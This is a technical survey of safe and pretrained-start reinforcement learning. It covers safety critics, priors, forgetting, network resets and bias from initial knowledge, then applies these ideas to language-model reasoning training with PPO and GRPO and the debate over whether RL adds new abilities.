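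*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes a policy that maximises return where a safe continuation exists and minimises further violations where none does. Many other methods limit only the expected total cost of violations, which a policy can satisfy while still being dangerous in particular states. The policy learns from recordings, so training involves no risky exploration, but it may still meet unfamiliar states when it starts to act.

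*V-OCBF* (2025) learns a *control barrier function* from recordings. This function gives each state a safety score, and the closer the robot gets to the boundary of the safe area, the more slowly its score is allowed to drop. For example, a robot approaching a cliff would have to slow down gradually instead of stopping at the last moment. A filter can correct any action that would break this rule, whatever task the robot is learning.

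### Warnings from other tasks and a guide without a goal

Some actions are bad in any task. A household robot should not drive down the stairs, whether it is fetching a cup or cleaning the floor. In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Karimpanal and colleagues look for actions that were consistently undesirable in earlier tasks. They assign artificial rewards to these actions and use those rewards to train a separate policy, the *prior*, which then guides exploration in new tasks.

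A separate prior can continue to guide exploration as the learner trains, while MaxQInit's starting values change. Both miss a hazard that was present in only some of the earlier tasks. The prior can also discourage a useful action if the earlier tasks never needed it.

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang and colleagues (2023) train a *guide* before the task is known. The guide is trained in a controlled environment, such as a laboratory, where mistakes are harmless. It receives a signal for unsafe behaviour but no reward for completing a task, so it learns to explore widely and safely.

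Once the designer specifies the task, a second policy, the *student*, begins to learn it. The guide helps choose the actions, and the student initially imitates it. This influence fades as the student becomes more reliable. Unlike the guide in Jump-Start RL, which takes the learner towards the goal, this guide has no information about the goal and can serve many tasks. However, it protects the student only against hazards that also occurred in the laboratory, and the student must learn the warnings itself before the guide's influence fades.

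### Forgetting the cliff

A learner that has stopped falling off a cliff may later start again. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton et al., 2016) found that networks trained by Q-learning kept returning to catastrophic states, even in simple tasks. If the learner stores its value estimates in a table, the estimate for stepping off the cliff stays at −100 once it stops taking that action, but in a neural network, updates for other actions can change that estimate.

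The learner normally corrects such changes by training again on past experience, but its memory is limited. Suppose it holds the latest 10,000 steps, and the learner falls twenty times in its first 1,000 steps and then not at all. After 11,000 steps, no fall is left in memory. The value of the cliff action can then drift upwards until the learner tries it again. The new fall is stored in memory, and the cycle can repeat. This can happen even if the network is still fully able to learn. A better policy makes this more likely because it produces fewer failures to train on.

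Lipton and colleagues add a *fear model*, a second network that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within a small number of steps. The program keeps the states that came shortly before a catastrophe in a separate memory, so later safe experience does not replace them. The learner's target then becomes

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where F(s′) is the estimated probability and λ sets the size of the penalty. This method learns from catastrophes that have already happened, so it prevents repeated falls better than first ones. The penalty can also keep the learner away from good states that lie close to danger.

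The other methods differ in how well they retain early information about hazards. Recovery RL puts the recorded failures in the critic's memory before learning starts, so the critic can keep training on them. SQRL's published procedure for the new task updates the policy but not the danger critic, so the critic retains what it learned about old hazards but cannot learn about new ones.

PI-SRL handles forgetting unusually safely. When its case base is full, it deletes the cases the learner uses least, which García and Fernández admit may include rare but valuable ones. If no case similar to a state remains, that state becomes unknown again and the teacher takes over. The learner therefore stays protected after losing a skill, as long as the teacher is still available.

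### What a promise of safety requires

The methods make different promises, and each depends on conditions that the designer has to check before the learner takes control:

| Method | What it aims to ensure | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded evolution | few crashes | the teachers are safe, and small changes to a network cause small changes in behaviour |
| PI-SRL | no failures while copying, few afterwards | the teacher can recover from unfamiliar states, similar states need similar actions, and similar actions have similar effects |
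| SQRL | failure risk below a chosen limit | the critic is accurate, its training covers the new task, and every safe state has a safe action |
| Recovery RL | few failures, with no formal guarantee | the recordings show the relevant hazards, and the recovery policy can escape them |
| Conservative safety critic | a bounded failure rate after each update | the critic overestimates danger, the data give a good estimate of the failure rate, and the policy changes slowly |
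| Action priors | fewer harmful experiments | the same actions are harmful in the new task |
| Safe guide | safe exploration of a new task | the practice environment has the same hazards and responds in the same way |

SQRL's guarantee also assumes that any action that can lead directly into an error state does so with a probability above the chosen limit, so it does not apply where smaller risks exist. The danger it limits is discounted, meaning that later failures count for less. With γ_D = 0.7, a certain fall ten steps ahead has a danger of only 0.03, below a limit of 0.05.

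The coverage condition is the hardest to reconcile with learning, because a learner usually has to go beyond familiar behaviour to improve. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the critic's training data include the states and actions that the learner meets in the new task. They made this assumption for their proof but not for their experiments, in which a four-legged robot had to run faster than it had during earlier practice and fell about 5% of the time.

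The guarantee from Bharadhwaj and colleagues does not need a perfect critic. With high probability, the failure rate of each new policy is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here χ is the allowed rate, ζ is the error from estimating the current rate with limited data, and Δ measures how much the critic overestimates danger. The last term depends on δ, the largest permitted change in the policy, and ε_C, which measures how much the new policy's actions could change the danger in the worst state. If γ = 0.99, ε_C = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this term is about 140. A failure probability can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information unless the critic's overestimate cancels most of that term. Reducing the term to 0.1 would require a δ of about five billionths, and the policy would then hardly change from one update to the next.

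## When the starting knowledge biases the final policy

A learner can stay safe throughout training and still end up with a worse policy than it would have found from a different start. In theory, tabular Q-learning avoids this because its values converge to the correct ones from any start, if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

### How an initial error fades

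Suppose an entry starts 50 too low and its target stays fixed. Each visit closes a fraction α of the gap, so the error after n visits is −50 × (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.1, the error is about −17 after ten visits, −6 after twenty and −0.3 after fifty.

Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, set out the conditions on the step sizes. For each state and action, the step sizes on successive visits must satisfy

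α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

The condition on the plain sum ensures that the updates eventually outweigh any starting value. A step size of 1/(n + 1)² on the nth visit, for example, violates it, and more than half of the initial error remains however often the learner repeats the action. The condition on the squares makes random variation in the outcomes average out. A fixed step size of 0.1 meets the first condition but not the second, so the initial error disappears but the estimate keeps fluctuating if outcomes are random.

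In practice the target moves, because it depends on the values of later states, which have initial errors of their own. In the corridor with −10 in every entry, a learner that pushes against the wall stays in the same cell, so the target for the push is γ times the push's own current value. Each update then removes only a fraction α(1 − γ) of the error. The number of pushes it takes to halve the error depends heavily on the step size:

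| Step size on the nth visit | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 69 | 693 |
| 1/n^0.6 | 23 | about 4,300 |
| 1/n | about 530 | about 10³⁰ |

Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, prove that with a step size of 1/n, the time to converge can grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), while with 1/n^ω, for ω between ½ and 1, it grows only polynomially. Bonnerjee, Lou and Wu, in *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LD2Z learning rate and its generalization*, study a schedule that lowers the step size linearly to zero by the end of training. They chose it because fixed and polynomially shrinking step sizes lead to either a persistent bias or very slow convergence.

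At temperature τ = 10, the Boltzmann learner first tries the corridor's plank bridge, whose value was wrongly set to −100, only after about 66,000 visits to the cell where it can choose the bridge. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the first try raises the value to about −90, which makes another try more likely. The next nineteen tries take another 43,000 visits and still leave the value at about −11, although the correct value is 1. All of these figures count visits, and designers choose a cautious start to prevent some of those visits.

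With ε = 0.1, ε-greedy exploration would produce the same twenty tries in about 800 visits, but its random steps would also send the learner over the edge in the other nine cells, a total of roughly 180 times.

The proof does not require the real machine to do the exploring. Singh et al. point out that an off-policy method such as Q-learning can, at least conceptually, separate exploration from control. A simulator or an expendable robot could therefore supply the missing visits, if it behaves enough like the real machine.

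### Data that stay near the teacher's route

García and Fernández list gaps in coverage as one of the main problems with initial knowledge. A learner that avoids unfamiliar states is less likely to suffer damage, but it never fills those gaps.

*Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qing and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of such a gap in a small example. The learner picks a point on a plane, and the reward has two peaks of different heights. The recordings cover only the lower peak. After it was pretrained on them with IQL, the learner stayed near the lower peak throughout online learning.

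Such a peak can trap a learner, just as the local minimum trapped the very poor helicopter policy. If the peaks are 1 apart and the exploration noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the higher peak is ten standard deviations away, and the learner will practically never sample it.

A neural network can also spread a wrong value to similar states. In an extreme case, the network cannot distinguish the corridor's ten cells and gives the step towards the edge the same value in all of them. If it trains on equally many examples from each cell, that value settles at −89.9, the average of nine falls and one crossing of the bridge. Raising the value to zero would require a hundred crossings for every fall in the training data. A better network could distinguish the bridge from the cliff, but only with data about the bridge.

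Missing data were only part of the problem in the two-peak example. Huang and colleagues also gave one learner expert data to guide it, but it still improved only slowly. They suspect that pretraining had left its network less able to change.

### Networks that learn less well after early training

The clearest evidence that early training can harm a network comes from image recognition. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained a network on half of a set of images until it stopped improving, then on the whole set. They compared it with a network trained on the whole set from random weights. Both fitted their training images equally well, but the network trained first on half the images was less accurate on new ones.

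| Accuracy on new images (CIFAR-10) | Random start | Trained on half the data first |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network, plain gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| 18-layer network, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Logistic regression, plain gradient descent | 40.5% | 39.6% |

Logistic regression, which has a single best solution, was hardly affected. The large network trained with Adam, a common training method that keeps running averages of past updates, also lost almost nothing on an easier set of images. But on CIFAR-10, a few passes through the first half of the data were enough to do harm. Some training settings closed the gap, but then training took about as long as from a random start, and the final weights had little in common with the initial ones.

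Even so, Ash and Adams found that pretraining often helped when there was little new data, and hurt when there was a lot. A robot that can make only fifty attempts is closer to the first case than a simulated robot that makes millions. Ash and Adams also used a fixed set of images, whereas a reinforcement learner with a poor policy goes on to collect poor data.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested this second case in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 steps of experience, and the program updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone. Normal training then resumed, but the robot had not recovered after almost a million more steps.

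Another experiment tested whether the data or the network caused poor performance. A learner that made nine updates per step did poorly on the same task. Nikishin and colleagues gave its stored experience to a new learner with random weights, which improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The original learner had therefore collected enough data to do well but could no longer learn from it.

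One remedy is to periodically reset some or all of the network's layers to random weights while keeping the stored experience. On a set of simulated control tasks, resets raised the average score, taken over the middle half of the results, from 501 to 656 for SAC and from 569 to 762 for a method that learns from images. The gain was largest with many updates per step, exceeding 100% for SAC with 32 updates. Deleting the stored experience as well hurt performance badly.

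Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the heavy-early-training experiment on a different task and revised the explanation. Their learners did recover, but those that had made more early updates took longer. During those updates, the estimated Q-values became extreme, even for the recorded actions. Overfitting would have produced accurate values for the recorded actions, so it cannot be the whole cause.

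They suspect that the growth begins when the critic overrates an action missing from the data, and that Adam's running averages then amplify the error. Keeping the policy close to the recorded actions made the growth much smaller, which supports the first part of this explanation. Rescaling the output of the critic's last hidden layer to a fixed length stopped the growth completely in this experiment, and the learner began improving as soon as normal training resumed. On a set of 15 tasks, this rescaling with eight updates per step did about as well as resets with 32 updates per step.

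A designer who sees a pretrained learner stall should therefore check the size of its Q-values before discarding its networks. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no correct Q-value can exceed 100. However, in a few of Hussing and colleagues' runs, the values collapsed from very high to very low, after which the network sometimes stayed stuck.

### Moving a pretrained policy into a fresh network

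Hussing and colleagues mainly studied the critic. Huang and colleagues studied the policy network after pretraining on recorded data, using the *fraction of active units* as a rough measure of how well the network can still adapt. Each hidden unit in their networks outputs zero when its input is negative, and then passes on no learning signal for that example.

Researchers pretrained policies for a simulated maze for 250,000, 500,000, one million and two million updates, with 20 random seeds each. All four groups scored about the same before online learning. But the longer the pretraining, the fewer network units were active and the less the policy improved online. The groups with one and two million updates hardly improved.

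The study's remedy, REFIT, moves the policy into a new network before online learning:

1. The program creates a policy network with random weights and freezes half of the units in each layer.
2. It trains the other half to reproduce the old policy's actions in the recorded states.
3. It unfreezes all the units and begins online learning. The critic keeps its pretrained weights, because copying the critic as well caused a sharp drop in performance.

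Across 16 datasets, REFIT raised the total score after 300,000 online steps by 35.4% for IQL and 20.3% for Cal-QL. The gains were uneven. About a quarter of the improvement for IQL came from one puzzle task, where the score rose from 25 to 99, and Cal-QL did worse with REFIT on three of the datasets. On six of the tasks, Huang and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately with IQL:

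| Policy at the start of online learning | Total score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Pretrained network | 362.0 |
| New network with random weights | 401.6 |
| New network that copies the old policy | 445.4 |
| The same, with half the units frozen while copying (REFIT) | 471.7 |

The copying results are better evidence than the correlation with active units, because the new network starts with roughly the old behaviour and still learns more. A network with random weights also overtook the pretrained one in total, even though it had to relearn the task. This is consistent with what Li and colleagues found, that resets often work well when the recorded behaviour is better than the pretrained policy. All of these scores come from simulators, where random first actions do no damage.

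### Skills that disappear before the learner needs them

Training can also make the learner lose starting knowledge that was correct. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) divides a task into states that the learner meets early and states that it can reach only after mastering the early ones. While the network trains on the early states, its updates also change what it does in the late ones. The learner doesn't get far enough to collect new data that would correct these changes.

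Suppose a robot has practised walking down stairs and now has to learn to open a door in front of the stairs. It may forget how to walk down the stairs while it learns to open the door.

The same thing can happen to a policy that was fairly good everywhere. If a copied policy makes small errors, they add up, so it rarely reaches the late states. It then loses its skill in those states while it corrects the early errors. Even a partial loss can make the policy fail almost every time. If a task needs twenty correct actions in a row, lowering the probability of each from 99% to 80% reduces the success rate from 82% to about 1%.

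Wołczyk and colleagues compared ordinary online learning with versions that protect the pretrained skills:

| Task | Pretrained skill | Ordinary online learning | Best protected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack, a dungeon game | copy of a rule-based player, just over 5,000 points | got worse and did not recover | over 10,000 points |
| Montezuma's Revenge, a video game | the rooms from Room 7 onwards | success in Room 7 fell and only partly recovered | success in Room 7 stayed close to the pretrained level |
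| Four-stage robot-arm task | the last two stages | about the same as learning from scratch | completed all four stages in 80% of attempts |

Two of the protective methods penalise the learner for choosing differently from the pretrained policy. *Rehearsal* applies the penalty in stored states from pretraining, so the learner keeps practising the late stages but can change its behaviour in the early ones. *Kickstarting* applies it in the states the learner currently visits. Kickstarting worked best in NetHack, where the pretrained policy was a reasonable guide from the beginning. It failed completely in the other two tasks because it held the learner to the pretrained policy's choices in early states that the policy had never learned to handle.

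Wołczyk and colleagues warn that such penalties can prevent improvement when the pretrained policy is suboptimal, and that it may be hard to identify the states where its behavior should be preserved. The designer has to know in advance where the pretrained policy was right.

A simple case shows how a permanent penalty distorts the result. Suppose steering at an angle a has a return of −(a − 1)², so the best angle is 1, but the teacher steers at 0. The designer subtracts wa² to keep the learner close to the teacher. The learner then gets the highest total at

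a = 1/(1 + w)

With a penalty weight of w = 1, the learner stops halfway between the teacher's angle and the best one, however much experience it collects. With w = 0.1, it reaches about 0.91. It reaches the best angle, 1, only if the penalty fades to zero. This is consistent with the trouble Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues had with a constant penalty.

### What the remedies cost in safety

Resetting the networks erases what the learner knew about dangerous actions along with its bad habits. Nikishin and colleagues report that performance fell after each reset and returned to its previous level within a few thousand steps. They reset SAC every 200,000 steps, so a run of a million steps includes four resets. If each recovery takes 5,000 steps, the learner spends only 2% of its training recovering, but a robot could break on any of those steps.

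One suggestion is to train the reset networks on stored experience before they control anything, or to mix the old and new policies for a while. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023) combines several learners into one so that performance does not collapse after a reset. On tasks that also measure unsafe behaviour, plain resets led to an unacceptable amount of it during training, which the combined learner avoided.

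A partial reset can also weaken warnings. Ash and Adams repaired their image networks by multiplying all the weights by a number λ below 1 and adding a little noise. With λ = 0.6, the networks became as accurate as ones trained from scratch and took much less time to train. In a simple network without constant terms, shrinking the weights doesn't change the ranking of the outputs, but it multiplies their size by λ once per layer.

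Ash and Adams did not try this on a critic, where the size of the values can matter as much as their order. In a critic with three such layers, λ = 0.6 would turn a value of −100 for the cliff into −21.6 before the noise is added. A greedy learner would still avoid the cliff. A Boltzmann learner with τ = 10 would have about a 3.7% chance of going over it at each step, up from 0.0015%.

REFIT preserves more of the old behaviour, but it checks the copy only in recorded states, so the new network may act differently in other states. It also resets the amount of random variation in the policy's actions to a default, which may be larger than before. Huang and colleagues tested a version that keeps the old amount of variation. Its total score on four tasks was 267.7, against 272.1 for the standard version, so a designer worried about damage would lose little performance by choosing it.

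A penalty that fades on a schedule, like any schedule based on time, leaves the learner less protected in the states it reaches late. A designer could instead rehearse those states at full strength until the learner reaches them, and only then let the penalty fade. The learner then still has the old skill on its first visit, but takes longer to discover a better one.

The most direct remedy is to test the actions the learner has avoided. In the corridor with the bridge, the table marks all ten steps towards the edge as deadly, but one of them is safe. A learner that tests them in random order falls 4.5 times on average before it finds the bridge. The bridge raises the return of a pass from about 0.39 to 0.59, so it would take more than a thousand passes to make up for those falls. A person could get the same information without a fall by walking along the corridor and looking over the edge.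 If nobody can check an action safely, the designer may reasonably accept the bias.

### A test for bias

A designer can check whether the initial knowledge still affects the result by training several learners that differ only in that knowledge and comparing them. If the learner stores its values in a table, part of this test needs no new experience. The designer can run Q-learning on the same recorded steps from two initial tables, one with 0 and one with −100 in the doubtful entries. With a fixed target and α = 0.1, the two versions of an entry differ by about 12 after twenty visits, but they still differ by 100 if the learner never tried the action. Where a large gap remains, the value still comes mainly from the designer.

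This replay cannot show what the learner would have done, and which data it would have collected, from another start. That requires separate training runs, in a simulator if the starts include unsafe ones:

1. Choose starts that disagree with each other, such as two different teachers, a hand-written rule and no prior knowledge.
2. Train each one with the same amount of experience and several random seeds.
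3. Switch off exploration and compare the average returns and the rates of failure.
4. Compare the actions that the final policies choose in a fixed list of states, including states away from the teacher's route.
5. Count how often each learner tried each action in those states.

Random variation can look like bias from the starting knowledge when there are few runs. Suppose two starting points lead to average returns of 90 and 80, and returns from individual runs have a standard deviation of 10. With five runs per starting point, the standard error of the difference is about 6, so the gap could easily be chance. With twenty runs each, it is about 3, and the gap is probably real.

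The combination of results suggests a cause:

| Final returns | Actions tried | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | Differ | some learners never collected the data they needed | test the neglected actions, or have a teacher show them |
| Differ | Similar | the network, the critic's values or a lasting penalty | train a fresh network on the weaker learner's data |
| Similar | Differ | several policies are about equally good | choose the one with fewer failures |
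| Similar | Similar | little bias, or a bias that all the starts share | look for actions that no learner tried |

Nikishin and colleagues made the comparison in the second row, which uses a fresh network. If the fresh network does well on the same data, the problem was in the old network, but if it also does badly, the data probably lack something, even though the counts looked similar. García and Fernández ran a small test of this kind when they compared four starting policies for the helicopter, and only the very poor one led to a clearly worse final policy.

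Agreement between the learners is weaker evidence than disagreement. If every learner's starting knowledge marks the bridge as deadly, they may all settle on the same route with the same return, and the returns won't show that the bridge is a short cut. The visit counts will at least show that no learner has tried it.

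## Language models as the starting point for reinforcement learning

In this section, the language model is itself the learner, rather than a source of Q-values for another program or part of a robot's policy. A designer can hardly test for bias from prior knowledge by comparing the model with a learner that has none, because such a learner writes random text and almost never earns a reward.

### Why random text earns nothing

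A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and the episode ends when the model picks a special end token. In mathematics training, a program then compares the final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

If a model can choose among 100,000 tokens and the shortest acceptable answer is five tokens long, a learner that picks tokens at random writes that answer about once in 10²⁵ attempts. Random steps get through the ten-cell corridor once in 11,000 attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the space of possible texts is so large that finding the reward from scratch is nearly impossible.

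*Pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, makes correct answers more likely. Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. It solved about 10% of them on the first attempt and 69% at least once in 256 attempts, which gives reinforcement learning plenty of successes to reinforce.

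The model may not need much pretraining to reach this point. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. For the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the share of school-level problems solved at the first attempt from about 2% to 18%. Some runs on the early copies failed to improve, and the 18% figure excludes them.

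What a model can learn through reinforcement learning also depends on the content of its pretraining data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested this with artificial arithmetic problems set in different contexts, such as a zoo or a school. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to solve problems in a context that made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not in one that made up 0.1% or was absent, even though half of the problems used in reinforcement learning had that context.

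### The cold start

Designers usually train a reasoning model in three stages:

1. The model learns to predict text from a large collection.
2. It copies a small set of worked examples, which teach it to write out its reasoning before it answers. Despite giving the learner extra knowledge, this stage has the name *cold start*.
3. It learns by reinforcement from its own attempts.

*DeepSeek-R1*, a 2025 paper by the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, describes one model trained without the second stage and one trained with it. The first, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit exploration. DeepSeek rewarded it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6%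 to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

DeepSeek began training R1 with a cold start, which was supervised training on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. During reinforcement learning, it also rewarded the model for the share of words in the right language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance. Second rounds of supervised training and reinforcement learning followed. Because R1 had these extra stages, comparing it with R1-Zero does not isolate the effect of the cold start. R1-Zero does show that a strong pretrained model can learn to reason at length without one.

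R1's sequence has remained a common model for later work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, treats it as the reference method and explains that the set of examples is kept small so that it does not constrain the reasoning that reinforcement learning discovers. The handbook also says that training without a cold start is unstable and leads to repetitive loops, which is a stronger criticism than DeepSeek's complaints about readability and mixed languages. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compares twenty publicly released models with their starting points, all of which wrote out long reasoning before reinforcement learning began.

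### A critic that favours short answers

*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard training method, uses a critic to estimate V(s), the final reward to expect given the text so far. It then calculates an *advantage* for each token, which measures how much better the text turned out than the critic had predicted:

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …, with δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and limits how much the policy can change in one update. The parameter λ, often 0.95, sets how much later prediction errors count toward a token's advantage. The discount factor γ is 1, so later rewards are not discounted.

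Designers often copy the critic's initial weights from a *reward model*, a network that scores finished responses. This seems natural because both networks turn a text into a number. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) found that this initialization made PPO fail on problems that need long reasoning. As soon as training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

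The reward model had been trained to score a response only at its end token, and it tended to give unfinished text a low score. When used as a critic, it therefore gave values that were too low early in each response and rose as the text grew. If V rises by 0.01 with every token, whatever the token is, then ignoring the final reward, a token five steps from the end gets an advantage of about 0.045, while a token hundreds of steps from the end gets 0.2. Yuan and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to this bias toward early tokens. The corridor learner with −10 in every entry had a similar problem, because whatever action it had just taken looked better than expected.

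Their remedy, *value pretraining*, trains the critic while the policy is fixed, as Shin and colleagues did with their second critic. The language model writes responses, and the critic learns to predict the actual final reward from each point in them. PPO begins once the critic's errors are small.

Yuan and colleagues also changed λ. With λ = 0.95, the reward at the end of a response has only 0.6% of its full weight a hundred tokens earlier. They therefore trained the critic with λ = 1 but kept a lower λ for the policy, because it reduces random variation in the policy's updates.

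A follow-up from the same company, ByteDance, by Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), *VAPO*, added five more changes to PPO. Both studies used a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters and AIME problems:

| Version | AIME score, Yuan and colleagues | AIME score, VAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method without value pretraining | not given | 11 |
| Full method without separate λ values | 29.4 | 33 |
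| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |

The columns are not directly comparable because Yuan and colleagues used a shorter text limit for these tests. The second row is the clearest evidence that initial values matter. Without value pretraining, VAPO scored only 11 even with the other six changes, and its answers collapsed as they had under ordinary PPO.

More value pretraining is not always better. When Yuan and colleagues pretrained the critic for 50, 100 or 150 steps and then ran PPO for 100 steps, the scores were 20.6, 30.1 and 25.1 respectively. They suspect that the critic overfitted in the longest run. The critic's error fell quickly at first and then more slowly. They interpret the first phase as the critic getting the scale of the values right, and the second as it learning which tokens help. Stopping after the first phase gave a worse result, so correcting the scale alone was not enough. They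 also conclude that a more skilled starting policy needs a critic that fits it more closely, because a poor critic can destroy that skill. Robot policies copied from a teacher also lost skill when paired with an unreliable critic.

### Comparing answers within a group

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the method behind R1, does without a learned critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the advantage of answer i is

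Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

This method has no critic whose initial values could be wrong, but it cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones within the same answer. VAPO argues for keeping a critic for this reason. It scored 60, compared with 50 for DAPO, a method related to GRPO, when both started from the same model.

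GRPO also gets no training signal from a question when all the answers fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the rewards are then all 0, so every advantage is 0 too. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, about 98% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct one. Because GRPO has no critic, all the prior knowledge that guides exploration is in the policy, and training cannot reinforce a solution that the policy never produces.

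### New abilities or better odds

Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more often. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 roughly measures how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

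Yue and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on new problems:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, a reinforcement-trained version of this model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, while the starting model solved the same 19 and four more. Lucky guesses could explain some successes over so many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On a set of school-level problems, the starting model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems they checked. They conclude that the pretrained model makes exploration possible but confines it, because text far from what the model would normally write is usually nonsense and earns no reward.

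Supporters of longer training disagree. Liu and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper on a method called ProRL that prolonged reinforcement learning can solve problems that the starting model misses even after many attempts. Yang later examined a second version, ProRL v2, among the twenty released models. He divides each gain in accuracy into three parts:

- **Finishing:** the model completes more answers before it reaches the limit on tokens.
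- **Reliability:** its completed answers are correct more often.
- **Reach:** it solves problems that the starting model completed eight times and got wrong every time, minus the cases where the reverse happened.

On physics problems, with answers limited to about 8,000 tokens as in its training, ProRL v2 owed its whole gain to finishing more answers. Across all twenty models, reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any set of physics or mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up when he drew new answers or read the reasoning. However, his starting models had already learned from stronger ones, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

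*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a smaller model. Reinforcement learning corrected the model's answers to 29 school-level problems, but the starting model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper still allows that longer training can add modest reasoning ability.

The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from an artificial task in which researchers know everything the model saw in pretraining. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) taught a small model to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a particular letter within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time required more than 256 tokens.

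The starting model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16. The trained model had learned to combine several rules into one valid step and reuse the combinations. For example, if "ae" reduces to "c" and "bc" reduces to "a", the model could go directly from "bae" to "a". Training the model to copy only its own successful attempts worked less well, because those attempts also contained invalid steps. GRPO compares successes with failures, so it can make steps that appear more often in failures less likely.

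This result conflicts with Yang's less than it seems to. The trained model succeeded by fitting known rules into a limited space, which Yang would largely count as finishing, but the combined steps were absent from its pretraining. Whether they are a new ability or a better use of old ones depends partly on how we define a new ability.

Task difficulty explains more of the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on problems of that length but not pass@128. When they trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the starting model could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose on longer problems too, by up to 42 percentage points. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds that the range of solvable problems can grow or shrink, depending on the training data, the test and the starting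 model.

Reinforcement learning therefore seems to help most on tasks slightly harder than those the starting model can do reliably. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and they do not show whether larger models or much longer training would have the same limit.

### When worked examples narrow the learner

Supervised examples can help a model find one solution but make it less likely to find others. Bansal and colleagues compared reinforcement learning alone with the usual sequence of supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, using one worked solution per problem for the supervised stage. With the usual sequence, pass@1 rose during reinforcement learning while pass@32 fell. Without the supervised stage, both rose. Supervised training also lowered scores on six tests unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, while reinforcement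 learning alone barely changed them.

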